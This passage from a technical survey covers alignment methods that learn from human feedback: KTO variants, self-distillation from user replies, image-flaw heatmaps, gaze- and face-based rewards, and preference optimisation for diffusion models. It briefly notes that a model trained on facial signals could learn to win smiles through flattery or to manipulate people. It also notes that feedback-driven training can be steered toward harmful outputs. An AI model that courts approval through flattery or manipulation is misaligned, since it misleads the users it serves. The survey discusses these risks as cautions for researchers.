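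In PPO, one frozen model can serve as both the reward model and the value network. This reduced peak memory by 27% and the time per training step by 19%, with similar reward scores. Nikulkov also tested a version that adds a small trainable part for value prediction. An AI judge preferred its answers in 33.7% of comparisons and those from ordinary PPO in 34.3%. Better credit for individual tokens made training more efficient here but did not improve the answers.

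### Scores and several qualities in a human-aware loss

None of these reward models includes an assumption about how people feel gains and losses. For human-aware losses, Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest a simple way to use scores. Answers above a threshold $\tau$ count as desirable, those below it count as undesirable, and scores further from the average get more weight. One loss that follows this suggestion, measuring distance from the threshold, would be

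$$|s-\tau|\,\Big[1-\sigma\big(q\,\beta(r_\theta(x,y)-z_0)\big)\Big], \qquad q = \begin{cases}+1 & \text{if } s>\tau\\ -1 & \text{if } s<\tau\end{cases}$$

where $s$ is the score. With a threshold of three stars, the ankle answer's two stars would make it undesirable with a weight of 1, while one star would give it a weight of 2. The weight changes how strongly training pushes, but not where it tries to end up. With enough training, a two-star answer would become as unlikely as a one-star answer. A loss that took the score seriously as a measurement would need to give the two answers different targets, and Ethayarajh and colleagues left such designs to later work.

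The threshold is also a second reference point, separate from $z_0$. Three stars may be a complaint from one rater and praise from another. Using each rater's average score as the threshold would account for this difference but require enough ratings from each person.

Two variants of KTO apply its feedback to smaller parts of an answer. *Step-KTO* (2025) combines a label for whether the final answer is correct with binary feedback on individual steps in mathematical reasoning. *Data-efficient Targeted Token-level Preference Optimization for LLM-based Text-to-Speech* (2025) weights each token by an estimate of how much it contributes to human utility, so that training can focus on the tokens that contribute most.

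Feedback is harder to learn from when it rates several qualities at once, because the labels can cancel out. Suppose a reader gives a rambling but accurate answer a thumbs up for accuracy and a thumbs down for relevance. With equal weights, KTO's losses for the two opposite labels always add up to 1, so their combined gradient is zero and the model learns nothing from them. The labels would no longer cancel if the reader attached them to different sentences.

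Even then, a designer would have to decide whether to apply the value function to each quality separately or to their total. Suppose an answer is 2 units better than the reader expected in accuracy and 2 units worse in relevance. If the designer adds these first, the total is zero and so is its felt value. If the designer first applies Tversky and Kahneman's median curve to each quality, the gain is worth 1.84 and the loss −4.14, so the answer feels bad overall. The designer faces the same choice between judging sentences separately and judging the whole answer. Experiments with readers would have to show which version fits them, and whether it is the same for every quality.

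### Words as feedback

Users can comment in their own words on what is wrong with an answer, so no form has to list every possible error. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, turn such comments into token rewards without a reward model or an outside annotator. Their method uses the fact that a language model can often correct its answer after seeing the user's reply.

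In their main example, a user asks whether water is wet and wants only YES or NO. The model answers "YES, water is wet." and the user replies, "I said YES or NO only." The system then runs the same model on its old answer again, this time with the user's reply inserted into the prompt as guidance. It does not generate a new answer. It only computes how likely each token of the old one would have been if the model had known about the reply. The credit for token $y_i$ is

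$$A_i = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i\,|\,x,o,y_{<i})}{\pi_\theta(y_i\,|\,x,y_{<i})},$$

where $x$ is the conversation before the answer and $o$ is the user's reply. Suppose "YES" had a probability of 0.70 originally and has one of 0.77 in hindsight. Its credit is about +0.1. If the comma after it falls from 0.60 to 0.03, its credit is −3.0. Later words may receive less blame than the comma, because once the model has written "YES, water is", the word "wet" is likely with or without the complaint.

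Training raises the probability of tokens with positive credit and lowers that of tokens with negative credit. On average, this has the same effect as moving the original policy towards the policy that has seen the user's reply, which is why Kleine Buening and colleagues call the method self-distillation. If the user answers the ankle advice with "Won't that burn my skin?", the credit should fall mainly on the words about ice, provided the model understands the objection.

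Kleine Buening and colleagues also give a theoretical justification, under assumptions they call idealised. If users tend to send the messages that give them the highest reward, and the model updates its probabilities by Bayes' rule, an answer's average credit equals the user's hidden reward minus a normalising term. But that term depends on the answer, so it doesn't cancel between two answers as $Z(x)$ does in DPO. Applying Bayes' rule literally could even reward the mistake. The complaint about YES or NO is most likely after an answer that ignored the instruction, so it is evidence that the model gave such an answer. In practice, the method avoids this by prompting the model to use the reply as guidance, so its support comes from the experiments rather than the theory.

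The training data came from WildFeedback, a selection of real chatbot conversations in which users showed signs of satisfaction or dissatisfaction. Kleine Buening and colleagues used about 14,000 conversations, which contained 50,000 answers with follow-up messages. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 had written the answers, so the models in the table learned from other models' answers. IFEval tests whether a model follows explicit instructions, and MMLU-Pro tests knowledge and reasoning. Each cell shows the score before and after training.

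| Model | AlpacaEval 2 | IFEval | Arena-Hard, mathematics and code | Arena-Hard, creative writing | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 37.9 → 46.1 | 81.9 → 83.2 | 9.0 → 7.8 | 8.0 → 7.9 | 58.1 → 58.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 49.3 → 51.9 | 83.9 → 85.0 | 14.0 → 15.5 | 13.7 → 16.2 | 62.5 → 63.3 |
| Olmo3-7B after supervised fine-tuning | 34.3 → 35.2 | 80.2 → 80.6 | 2.4 → 2.4 | 1.4 → 1.4 | 23.7 → 24.0 |
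| Olmo3-7B after DPO | 50.4 → 51.8 | 80.2 → 80.4 | 1.7 → 2.0 | 8.2 → 10.0 | 28.4 → 28.7 |

Most of the gains are small, and only the 4B model's gain on AlpacaEval is large. The gains did not come from imitating GPT-4, since the 4B model's AlpacaEval score fell to 18.9 when Kleine Buening and colleagues trained it to copy the stored answers. The choice of conversations also mattered. When trained on the same number of random conversations, Qwen3-8B reached only 50.7 on AlpacaEval and lost 0.6 points on mathematics and code. This loss is small for unfiltered data, but the result suggests that most of the useful information lies in the minority of conversations where users react to the answer.

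To adapt a model to one person, Kleine Buening and colleagues trained it only on that person's replies, because learning from everyone's replies mixes personal wishes with general corrections.

In these experiments, other language models simulated the users. One simulated user wanted concise, casual answers suitable for beginners. Qwen3-4B beat its original version in more than 85% of comparisons after 50 exchanges, and in more than 95% after 200. These win rates matched or exceeded those from putting a full description of the user's preferences in the prompt. When the user's preferences were reversed after 250 exchanges, the model adapted again. In another test, Qwen3-8B learned three compatible preferences one after the other and kept the earlier ones.

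Real users would be harder to learn from than the simulated ones, which commented on style, and nothing else, after every answer. Many people move on to their next question without commenting. The model that simulated the user also judged the results and was told to ignore factual accuracy, so a pleasantly brief answer could win despite being wrong. The method also changes the model's weights, so serving many people would require a separate copy of the model or a set of additional weights for each person.

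In the examples that Kleine Buening and colleagues examined, irrelevant replies did little harm. After the model had drafted an email, a question about 27 × 4 left the credits close to zero, while a request for a more formal tone gave words such as "Hey" strongly negative credit. But a relevant reply can be wrong. If a user insists that an hour of ice on bare skin is fine, the model may assign a higher probability to its own dangerous sentence in hindsight and learn to repeat it. Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't distinguish honest feedback from attempts to steer the model towards harmful behaviour. They suggest adding principles for interpreting replies to the hindsight prompt, but they did not test this.

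## Feedback from images, gaze, voice and facial expression

Researchers use "multimodal feedback" to mean two things. One is judgements about outputs other than text, as when someone marks a malformed hand in a generated picture. The other is signals other than words or ratings, as when a camera records a user frowning at advice to hold ice against bare skin. A frown is involuntary and has to be interpreted, whereas people mark a hand deliberately and most would agree that six fingers is a mistake.

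### Marking flaws in generated images

In *Rich Human Feedback for Text-to-Image Generation*, Liang, He and colleagues (2023) collected feedback on about 18,000 images, most of them from versions of the Stable Diffusion generator. Annotators clicked on every spot that looked physically implausible or didn't match the prompt, and each click stood for a disc with a radius of one twentieth of the image's height. Annotators also marked the words in the prompt that were missing or wrong in the image, and scored the image from 1 to 5 for plausibility, match with the prompt, aesthetics and overall quality. Three people judged each image, and averaging their discs produced a heatmap in which a spot marked by all three has a value of 1 and a spot marked by only one has a value of a third.

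A model trained on these labels predicted the heatmaps for implausible regions fairly well, with a correlation of 0.56, but the correlation for mismatches with the prompt was only 0.21. One likely reason is that annotators can't click on an object that is missing from a picture, just as they can't mark a warning that is missing from an answer.

Liang and colleagues then used the predicted plausibility scores to select good images for further training a different generator, Muse. Six annotators compared Muse's images from before and after this training, without knowing which were which. They preferred the later images in 52% of cases and the earlier ones in 17%. This supports scoring plausibility separately but does not test the heatmaps, which were not used in the training.

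In *ImageDoctor*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a newer model on the same dataset and turned its heatmaps into a reward for each pixel. On ImageReward, an automatic measure of how much people would like an image, Stable Diffusion 3.5 scored 0.82 before training, 1.03 after training on whole-image scores, and 1.10 when the reward also included heatmaps. They measured these gains only with automatic metrics.

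*Diagnose-to-Generate* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence, with a dataset of 600,000 generated images in which annotators drew boxes around structural flaws and named the type of each. Two annotators labelled each image independently, and their boxes overlapped by 79% on average. Two smaller datasets have more detailed labels. *Agentic Retoucher for Text-To-Image Generation* (2026) adds short descriptions to 27,507 marked regions in 6,025 images, and nearly half of the regions are hands. *AGIDefect-4K* (2026) has exact outlines and written explanations for flaws in 4,000 images.

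Li and colleagues trained a detector on their boxes and used it to reward an image generator, FLUX.1-dev. For image $i$, the reward at position $(h,w)$ is

$$R_i(h,w) = R_i^{\text{base}} - \lambda\,M_i(h,w),$$

where $R_i^{\text{base}}$ is a quality score for the whole image and $M_i$ is close to 1 inside a flagged box and 0 far away from it. As in GRPO, training then compares each reward with those of other images for the same prompt, but separately at every position. Suppose four images have a base reward of 1, $\lambda$ is 0.5, and one image has a six-fingered hand. At the hand, the rewards are 0.5, 1, 1 and 1, so the flawed image is 1.7 standard deviations below average. Everywhere else the four images are equal. The location-specific update therefore pushes the generator away from the bad hand and leaves the background alone.

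This only works if the hand is in the same place in all four images. Li and colleagues therefore give the images a common layout and let them differ only in the late steps of generation. With the common layout, 85.6% of images were free of flaws. Without it, the share was 70.3%, hardly more than the 69.5% for training on a whole-image reward.

Because the same detector supplied the training reward, Li and colleagues also used an independent detector of malformed people and a blind test in which experts compared 300 pairs of images. The table gives the share of images in which the independent detector found no flaw and the share of comparisons each version won against the original generator.

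| Method | No flaw detected | Preferred by experts |
|---|---|---|
| Original generator | 42.2 | 50.0 |
| Whole-image reward | 44.5 | 42.1 |
| Preference training on flagged regions | 60.5 | 58.3 |
| Redrawing flagged regions afterwards | 68.2 | 62.5 |
| Region-level reward | 74.8 | 82.5 |

Training on the whole-image reward made the images less popular, probably because it also altered faces, lighting and backgrounds. Such rewards may also miss structural flaws. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that widely used ones are poor at detecting visual artefacts. Part of the gap in the table could therefore come from knowing that an image has a flaw, rather than from knowing where it is. Giving the whole-image method the detector's output as a single number would separate these two effects.

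### Correcting answers about images

Vision-language models take an image and a question and answer in text. They often hallucinate, describing things that are not in the image. In *RLHF-V* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2023), annotators rewrote only the false segments in about 1,400 answers. The average answer had 64 words and 2.65 corrections, most often to objects, positions or numbers. Each corrected answer forms a preference pair with the original.

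Yu and colleagues changed DPO so that corrected words count for more. They replace the logarithm of an answer's probability with

$$\frac{1}{N}\Big[\sum_{i\in\text{unchanged}}\log\pi(y_i|x,y_{<i}) + \gamma\sum_{i\in\text{corrected}}\log\pi(y_i|x,y_{<i})\Big],$$

where $\gamma = 5$ and $N$ is the total weight of all the tokens. If six out of 60 tokens are corrections, they make up 10% of the answer but have 36% of the weight.

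People checked the resulting model's answers to 146 test questions. The share with at least one hallucination fell from 74.7% to 55.5%, but the special weighting contributed little. Fine-tuning on an existing dataset of questions about images, without any corrections, lowered the share to 65.1%. Ordinary DPO on the corrected pairs lowered it to 57.5%, which is only three more answers with hallucinations than with the weighting. Ordinary DPO gets much of the weighting's benefit because the two answers in a pair are identical up to the first correction, so the terms for those tokens cancel.

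With 200 corrections, Yu and colleagues got a hallucination rate similar to that from 2,200 rankings of whole answers in another dataset. The answers in the two datasets also came from different models, which could explain some of the difference in how many examples were needed.

Later work has either collected more human labels or done without them. *MM-RLHF* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) collected 120,000 human-labelled preference pairs and reports that training on them improved a 7B model's safety by 60% and its conversational ability by 19.5%. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models by Self-Injecting Hallucinations* (2025) describes a shift in the source of feedback from human annotators to GPT-4, then to open models, and finally to the model being trained. In *Aligning with Your Own Voice* (2026), for example, a model corrects its own image descriptions, and DPO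 uses the corrected descriptions as the preferred answers.

Alqahtani, Alharthi and Behzad (2026), in *Beyond Seeing*, tested whether it helps to record how serious each error is. Starting from 8,386 existing pairs, they had AI judges check the corrections and then trained with the loss

$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\Delta - \lambda\bar S]\big),$$

where $\Delta$ is DPO's gap between the two answers before scaling by $\beta$, and $\bar S$ runs from 0 for no error to 1 for a major one. A serious error thus requires a wider gap. The share of image descriptions with an invented object fell from 53.0% to 36.0%, compared with 37.7% for ordinary DPO. On a second benchmark, ordinary DPO did slightly better on two of the three measures of hallucination and equally well on the other. Neither method improved answers to yes/no questions about which objects were present, and both made descriptions cover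 slightly less of the image.

The settings make this a weak test of severity labels. With $\beta = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 0.5$, a major error shifts the number inside $\sigma$ by 0.05 and a minor one by 0.017. At the start of training, a major error therefore has an effect on the update less than 2% stronger than that of a minor one.

### Gaze in a reward model

Few users rate answers, but everyone who reads one moves their eyes. Lopez-Cardona, Segura and colleagues (2024), in *Seeing Eye to AI*, added reading times to a reward model in four steps:

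1. An existing model predicts how people would read each token of the prompt and answer. One version predicts only the total time spent on the token. Another predicts five features, including the length of the first look and the number of looks.
2. A small network converts these features into vectors of the same size as the reward model's token embeddings.
3. The system either places the new vectors before the text, between two special markers, or adds them to the embeddings of the matching tokens.
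4. The reward model gives the answer a score, and training uses the usual Bradley-Terry loss.

Lopez-Cardona and colleagues tested several versions of a reward model that uses gaze, with three base models of seven to eight billion parameters. Every version predicted people's preferences better than the same reward model without gaze. With the best version for each base model, accuracy rose from about 66% to between 70% and 72% on 416 test pairs from the OASST1 dataset, and from about 54% to between 59% and 62% on 364 pairs from HelpSteer2. However, the reward models without gaze scored only between 41% and 51% on the broader RewardBench test, no better than guessing.

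The gaze data for these preference datasets are predictions from models trained on earlier eye-tracking recordings of people reading other English texts. Predicted gaze depends only on the text, so it may help a reward model identify hard or important words, but it cannot reveal what a particular reader thinks of an answer. Repeating the experiment with shuffled reading times, or with simple features such as word length, would show whether the gain is related to reading.

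In *Integrating Cognitive Processing Signals into Language Models*, Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and Arapakis (2025) list two studies that use gaze for alignment: this one and one that builds preference data for DPO. Both used predicted gaze, whereas many of the listed studies on other tasks, such as reading comprehension and hate speech detection, used real gaze recordings.

### Dividing one rating among the turns of a conversation

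*Aligning Dialogue Agents with Global Feedback* (2025) uses signals recorded in CANDOR, a set of 1,656 video conversations between pairs of people. The conversations average 31 minutes and 159 turns. Afterwards, participants rated how positive or negative they had felt overall. The task is to divide the credit for that rating among the other person's remarks.

Software first measures the listener's pitch, loudness, gaze, nods, smiles and facial emotions during each remark, and converts the averages into words. A language model, o3-mini, then reads the transcript with these descriptions and divides the final rating $R$ among the speaker's remarks so that

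$$\sum_t r_t = R.$$

If the rating is 10, the model might give 8 points to a sympathetic question, 4 to a joke and −2 to an interruption. A smaller reward model learns to predict these points from text alone, and PPO uses it to train Llama 2, so the finished assistant doesn't need a camera.

Crowd workers read conversations and chose which of several models' replies best met each criterion. The table gives the share of workers who picked each version as the one they would talk to again, or as the one that met the criterion for positive feeling. ESConv is a separate dataset of emotional-support conversations.

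| Reward used to train Llama 2 | CANDOR, talk to again | CANDOR, positive | ESConv, talk to again | ESConv, positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 16.3 | 22.0 | 17.1 | 17.0 |
| Facial expression alone | 9.3 | 12.7 | 18.0 | 22.1 |
| Rating and facial expression, combined by a hand-written rule | 23.3 | 25.7 | 31.1 | 29.1 |
| Rating divided by o3-mini, transcript only | 20.0 | 25.3 | 31.1 | 35.0 |
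| Rating divided by o3-mini, transcript and listener's signals | 21.3 | 23.3 | 39.9 | 36.0 |

On CANDOR, the listener's signals added almost nothing to what o3-mini could do with the transcript. They appeared to help more on ESConv, but the researchers trained each version only once, so chance differences between runs could be large. The signals also had little effect on the final reward model, which scored remarks that met with a positive facial expression only 0.012 higher than other remarks. A reward model trained on facial expression alone scored them 0.256 higher.

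The extra warmth may also have made the replies less sensible. On ESConv, workers judged 92% of the original Llama's replies sensible, but only 77% of those from the version trained with the listener's signals.

### Inferring a judgement from a signal

In one CANDOR conversation, a speaker asks whether the other person has finished college. From the transcript alone, o3-mini treated the question as neutral or slightly positive. When it also received the listener's signals, it gave the question a clearly negative score. The researchers suggest that the listener's face or voice may have shown discomfort. That is plausible, but the listener rated only the whole conversation and never said what they thought of the question.

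How much a smile reveals depends on how often the same person smiles at answers they dislike:

$$\frac{P(\text{liked}\,|\,\text{smile})}{P(\text{disliked}\,|\,\text{smile})} = \frac{P(\text{smile}\,|\,\text{liked})}{P(\text{smile}\,|\,\text{disliked})}\times\frac{P(\text{liked})}{P(\text{disliked})}$$

Suppose two users each like 70% of answers and smile at 60% of the ones they like. The first smiles at only 10% of the answers they dislike, so a smile raises the chance that they liked an answer from 70% to 93%. The second, who is polite or amused by mistakes, smiles at 50% of the answers they dislike, so a smile raises the chance to only 74%. A system that used the first user's figures for the second would be far too confident that a smile meant they liked the answer.

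Gaze is even more ambiguous. A user may look at a sentence for a long time because it is useful or alarming, or because something distracted them. Rewarding long looks could also teach the model to write confusing sentences, since these take longer to read. Predicted gaze could provide a baseline. If an average reader would need three seconds for a sentence and this user takes six, the extra three seconds might reflect the user rather than the text. The system would still have to find out why the user took longer.

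Before a developer uses such a signal as a personal reward, researchers should record people's eyes or faces while they read an assistant's answers, then ask them separately what they thought of each answer. The signal would have to predict a person's judgements of new answers better than the text and their past ratings do. If adding gaze raised accuracy from 64% to 67% and changed 15% of the predictions, detecting the gain reliably would take about 1,300 independent judgements. Swapping in another reader's gaze for the same answer should remove the gain; if it doesn't, the signal is not personal. Repeating the recordings weeks later and on other topics would show whether a long look still means the same thing.

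Even an accurate signal could become unreliable once a model is trained on it, because the model could learn to provoke smiles with jokes and flattery. To test for this, the same people would have to compare the trained model's answers with those of an ordinary personalised model, without knowing which was which, and someone would have to check the answers for accuracy.

### Consent and privacy

Users can choose not to tap thumbs down, but they can't easily stop their faces from reacting. A recording also captures information unrelated to their judgement of the answer, such as signs of tiredness or illness, and sometimes other people in the room. Software on the user's device could reduce the recording to a reading time for each sentence, but even those times could reveal that someone lingered over a particular symptom.

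Lopez-Cardona and colleagues name privacy as one reason why real gaze data are scarce, and say that their own study raises no privacy concerns because all its gaze data are synthetic. *Aligning Dialogue Agents with Global Feedback* warns that a model able to detect tiny facial movements could use them to manipulate people. A planned licence would forbid some harmful uses, but it would not stop a company from building its own version. In one survey, people were less willing to let an assistant learn from their physiological signals than from any other kind of data.

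Neither study records the assistant's eventual users, which protects their privacy. Predicted gaze requires no eye tracker, and the dialogue method uses video only of the people in the original dataset. But the resulting rewards are the same for everyone. To learn what one user's frown means, a developer would have to record that user's face and ask for enough ratings to interpret it.

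## Extending the objectives to image generators, diffusion language models and robots

Calculating the implied reward in a human-aware loss requires an output's exact probability under both the policy and the reference model. Language models that write one token at a time provide these probabilities, but many image generators, some newer language models and many robot controllers do not. To use DPO or KTO on these systems, researchers need a substitute they can compute.

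### Scoring one denoising step

Many image generators are diffusion models. To train one, developers add random noise to pictures in many small steps until only noise remains, and teach a network to predict the noise in each noisy version. To make a new picture, the program starts with pure noise and removes a little at each step. Countless sequences of half-finished pictures can lead to the same final picture, so computing its probability would mean adding up the probabilities of all those sequences.

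A single step is easier. The program picks the next, slightly cleaner picture $x_{t-1}$ from a bell curve around the network's best guess, and the formula for that curve gives its probability. The implied reward for one step then depends on which network predicts the noise better:

$$r_t = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(x_{t-1}|x_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_{t-1}|x_t)} \;\approx\; c_t\Big(\|\epsilon-\epsilon_{\mathrm{ref}}\|^2 - \|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta\|^2\Big)$$

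Here $\epsilon$ is the added noise, $\epsilon_{\mathrm{ref}}$ and $\epsilon_\theta$ are the two networks' predictions, and $c_t$ depends only on the step. Diffusion-DPO (Wallace et al., 2023) puts the step rewards of a preferred and a rejected image into DPO's loss.

Li, Kallidromitis and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Diffusion Models by Optimizing Human Utility*, did the same with KTO, so that a like or dislike for a single picture is enough. Their method, Diffusion-KTO, picks a step at random and maximises

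$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma\big(w\,\beta\,(r_t - z_0)\big)\Big],$$

where $w$ is +1 for a liked picture and −1 for a disliked one. As in KTO, the reference point $z_0$ comes from mismatched examples in the batch. The scale $\beta$ is 5,000, so tiny improvements count. If the reference model's squared error on a liked picture is 0.2500, the policy's is 0.2498, and both $c_t = 1$ and $z_0 = 0$, the scaled gain is 1 and the value rises from 0.50 to 0.73.

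Li and colleagues used Diffusion-KTO to train Stable Diffusion 1.5 on Pick-a-Pic, a dataset in which people choose between two generated pictures. They counted a picture as liked if anyone had preferred it. Crowd workers who compared pictures for 100 prompts preferred Diffusion-KTO to the original model 75% of the time, to supervised fine-tuning 72% of the time and to Diffusion-DPO 69% of the time. The study collected 300 responses. If these were split evenly among the three comparisons, each figure has a margin of error of about nine points, and all three are still clearly above half.

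The automatic scores are less consistent. On Pick-a-Pic prompts, Diffusion-KTO beat Diffusion-DPO 78% of the time according to ImageReward but only 52% according to HPS v2, another model of human preferences. On a different set of prompts, Diffusion-DPO did slightly better according to HPS v2.

Li and colleagues also trained with three different value functions: KTO's sigmoid, DPO's $\log\sigma$, and a risk-seeking curve that gets steeper as gains grow. The sigmoid had the highest average score on PickScore, a third preference model. In a toy experiment with points on a plane, DPO's curve pushed the model away from the bad points so hard that it overshot the good ones, while the risk-seeking curve tolerated some bad points. These comparisons are better evidence about the curve than the one with Diffusion-DPO, but they don't establish that the sigmoid matches how people see pictures. The sigmoid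 may have done better for the purely statistical reason that it tolerates wrong labels, which are common when a picture counts as liked after a single win. Li and colleagues call the choice of curve an open question.

Scoring steps also raises a psychological problem, because people see only the finished picture, while Diffusion-KTO applies the value function to changes between noisy intermediate versions. Since that function is nonlinear, the average value of the steps can differ from the value of the whole.

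### Online training and personal taste

Image researchers have since moved towards online reinforcement learning. The overview in *Personalize at Test Time* (Bai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) lists six methods based on GRPO, including Flow-GRPO, and eight based on DPO or related objectives, but does not mention Diffusion-KTO. The GRPO methods learn from a reward model's scores for newly generated images. They still need a probability for each step, but their loss was not designed to follow prospect theory's curve.

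These methods depend on the reward model, and a generic one can make pictures worse. For *Personalizing Text-to-Image Generation to Individual Taste*, Maerten, Verwiebe and colleagues (2026) collected 70,000 ratings from about 200 people on pictures by two recent generators, Flux 2 and Nano Banana. They trained a model to predict each person's ratings, using a user embedding and details such as age. A language model then rewrote prompts repeatedly, keeping whichever version produced the picture with the highest predicted rating.

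In 7,650 blind comparisons, people judged pictures tuned to their own taste, other participants' tastes or generic reward models. The scores below use the Elo scale from chess, where a 27-point lead means winning about 54% of comparisons.

| Picture | Score |
|---|---|
| Tuned to the viewer | 1065 |
| Tuned to another participant | 1038 |
| Not tuned | 1016 |
| Tuned to HPSv3, a generic reward model | 959 |
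| Tuned to Q-Align, a generic reward model | 922 |

Tuning a picture to someone else's taste produced nearly half of the improvement over the untuned picture that tuning it to the user's own taste did. The remaining, modest improvement is an estimate of what personalisation adds. Predicting taste is also hard where people disagree. On pairs that different users ranked in opposite orders, the model was right 61% of the time for users it had trained on and 55% of the time for new ones.

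Bai and colleagues modelled personal image preferences using the past choices of 631 Pick-a-Pic users. They reduced about 500 visual attributes, such as art style and mood, to 50 shared scores and learned each user's weights on them, much as Shenfeld and colleagues did for text. Personal weights predicted 77.1% of held-out choices, compared with 69.5% for a single set of weights shared by all users. This gain is far larger than personal reward models achieved on real conversations, possibly because most of these users had made more than 60 choices. Overlap between the training and test data may also have contributed, since Pick-a-Pic users often judge several pictures for the same prompt and a random split can put very similar pairs in both.

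Bai and colleagues apply a user's reward without changing the generator. They adjust the noise it starts from, taking 30 small steps in the direction that raises the reward. GPT-5.5 judged the resulting pictures better than the unadjusted ones in 63.0% of comparisons, using a profile it had built from ten of the user's choices. The figure therefore does not measure what the users themselves would have preferred.

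Changing the starting noise and rewriting the prompt both avoid the original obstacle, because neither requires computing the probability of a picture. Other researchers train the generator itself to suit personal taste. *Personalized Image Editing in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Collaborative Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) adapts DPO to edit pictures according to a user's likes and dislikes, and *Sell It Before You Make It* (2025) describes a system at Alibaba that models group preferences.

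### Estimating the probability of an answer

Diffusion language models mask tokens instead of adding noise. During training, the model learns to predict an answer's masked tokens from the visible ones. To write an answer, it starts with every token masked and fills them in over several steps, in no fixed order.

The usual stand-in for an answer's log probability is the evidence lower bound (ELBO). For an answer $y$ of $L$ tokens, one version is

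$$\mathcal{B}_\pi(y|x) = \mathbb{E}_{l}\,\mathbb{E}_{y_l}\left[\frac{L}{l}\sum_{i\ \text{masked}}\log p(y^i\,|\,y_l,x)\right] \;\le\; \log\pi(y|x).$$

The program picks a random number $l$ between 1 and $L$, masks $l$ tokens to get $y_l$, and adds up the log probabilities that the network $p$ gives to the correct tokens. It then multiplies the sum by $L/l$ to scale it to all $L$ tokens, and averages the result over many draws.

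Suppose the network gives each word of the two-word answer "Rest it" a probability of 20% when both are masked and 80% when only that word is masked. Masking both words gives $2\log 0.2 = -3.22$, and masking one gives $2\log 0.8 = -0.45$. The average is −1.83, which is the logarithm of the answer's true probability, $0.2 \times 0.8 = 0.16$. The ELBO is exact here, but any single draw is off by about 1.4.

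The ELBO is also biased when the order of writing affects the answer's probability. If an answer had a probability of 16% when the model wrote the first word first and 4% when it wrote the second word first, its overall probability would be 10%. The logarithm of that probability is −2.30, but the ELBO would be −2.53. *LLaDA 1.5* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) treats this bias as negligible for well-trained models and focuses on the random error.

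Random errors in the estimated reward gap don't cancel out in DPO's loss, because the loss is curved. If the model already ranks a pair correctly, with a true scaled reward gap of 2, but the estimate is 0 half the time and 4 the other half, the loss averages 0.36 instead of 0.13. The steepness of the loss, which determines how strongly the pair changes the model, averages 0.26 instead of 0.12. For a pair that the model ranks wrongly, with a true gap of −2, the same noise lowers the steepness from 0.88 to 0.74. The wrongly ranked pair therefore gets only about three times as much correction as the other, compared with seven times without noise, and a larger share of the training signal comes from pairs that the model has already learned.

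### Less noise in LLaDA 1.5

Zhu and colleagues prove that the average error in the loss is no larger than the standard deviation of the estimated reward gap. Their method, variance-reduced preference optimisation, reduces that deviation by averaging eight draws for each ELBO, using a different masking level for every draw, and applying the same masks to the policy and the reference model.

The third change, using the same masks for both models, requires no extra computation and has the largest effect. Suppose training has raised the policy's probabilities for "Rest it" from 20% and 80% to 25% and 85%, so the true implied reward is 0.28. If both models see the same masks, a single draw gives an estimate of 0.12 or 0.45. If they see different masks, the estimate can be as low as −2.33 or as high as 2.89, because it also includes the difference between an easy and a hard set of masks.

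Zhu and colleagues applied the method to LLaDA, a diffusion language model with eight billion parameters, using 350,000 preference pairs. Scores rose from 78.6 to 83.3 on GSM8K, from 49.4 to 52.4 on the programming test HumanEval, from 62.2 to 66.2 on IFEval and from 10.0 to 14.3 on Arena-Hard. They ranked the training data with a reward model and replaced some answers with better ones from other language models, so the data may account for much of the improvement.

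Their comparison of different settings shows how much the noise itself matters:

| Draws per ELBO | Variance of the reward gap | Variance of the gradient | GSM8K | HumanEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 83.3 | 52.4 | 14.3 |
| 4 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 82.8 | 51.2 | 13.9 |
| 4, all at one masking level | 7.3 | 4.7 | 81.4 | 48.2 | 13.8 |
| 4, different masks for the two models | 2183.7 | 10.6 | 82.0 | 47.0 | 15.6 |
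| 1 | 44.0 | 13.0 | 80.1 | 50.6 | 13.5 |

Using different masks made the variance of the reward gap about a thousand times larger, yet the GSM8K score fell by less than a point and the Arena-Hard score was the best of all. This may be because the model is updated using the gradient, whose variance rose only fourfold. The slope of the logistic loss limits that rise because it never exceeds one, however wrong the estimate is. Less noise probably helps, but most of the differences between these scores are small enough to be due to chance.

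### Single labels for diffusion language models

Jindal, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization*, replaced the preference pairs with single good or bad labels. Their method, ELBO-KTO, estimates the implied reward $\hat r_i$ of each answer as the policy's ELBO minus the reference model's, with shared masks. The loss for a batch of $m$ answers is

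$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\lambda_i\Big[1-\sigma\big(s_i\,\beta\,(\hat r_i-\hat b)\big)\Big], \qquad \hat b = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\hat r_j,$$

where $s_i$ is +1 for a good answer and −1 for a bad one. Noise distorts this loss too. But the sigmoid is at most a quarter as steep as the logistic loss can be, so the same error in the scaled reward can shift the loss only a quarter as far.

The baseline $\hat b$ replaces KTO's reference point. It is the average implied reward of the batch, so it needs no mismatched pairs or extra computation, and unlike KTO's reference point it can fall below zero. Jindal and colleagues chose it because it minimises the variance of the centred rewards. In a batch with equal numbers of good and bad answers, it also lies midway between their average rewards, which is where Binary Classifier Optimization puts its constant $\delta$. In three pairs of training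 runs, using the baseline raised the win rate by 5.3 to 9.3 points compared with using none. A working reference point therefore seems to help, but for statistical reasons that have little to do with what readers expect from an answer.

GPT-4o-mini compared the original LLaDA's answers before and after ELBO-KTO training on each of two datasets. The trained model won 65.9% of comparisons on kto-mix-14k, a set of about 13,500 labelled answers, and 62.3% on UltraFeedback. A newer judge gave similar results. Training on UltraFeedback also raised the model's GSM8K score from 79.5 to 82.8, while its scores on four other tests changed by less than a point.

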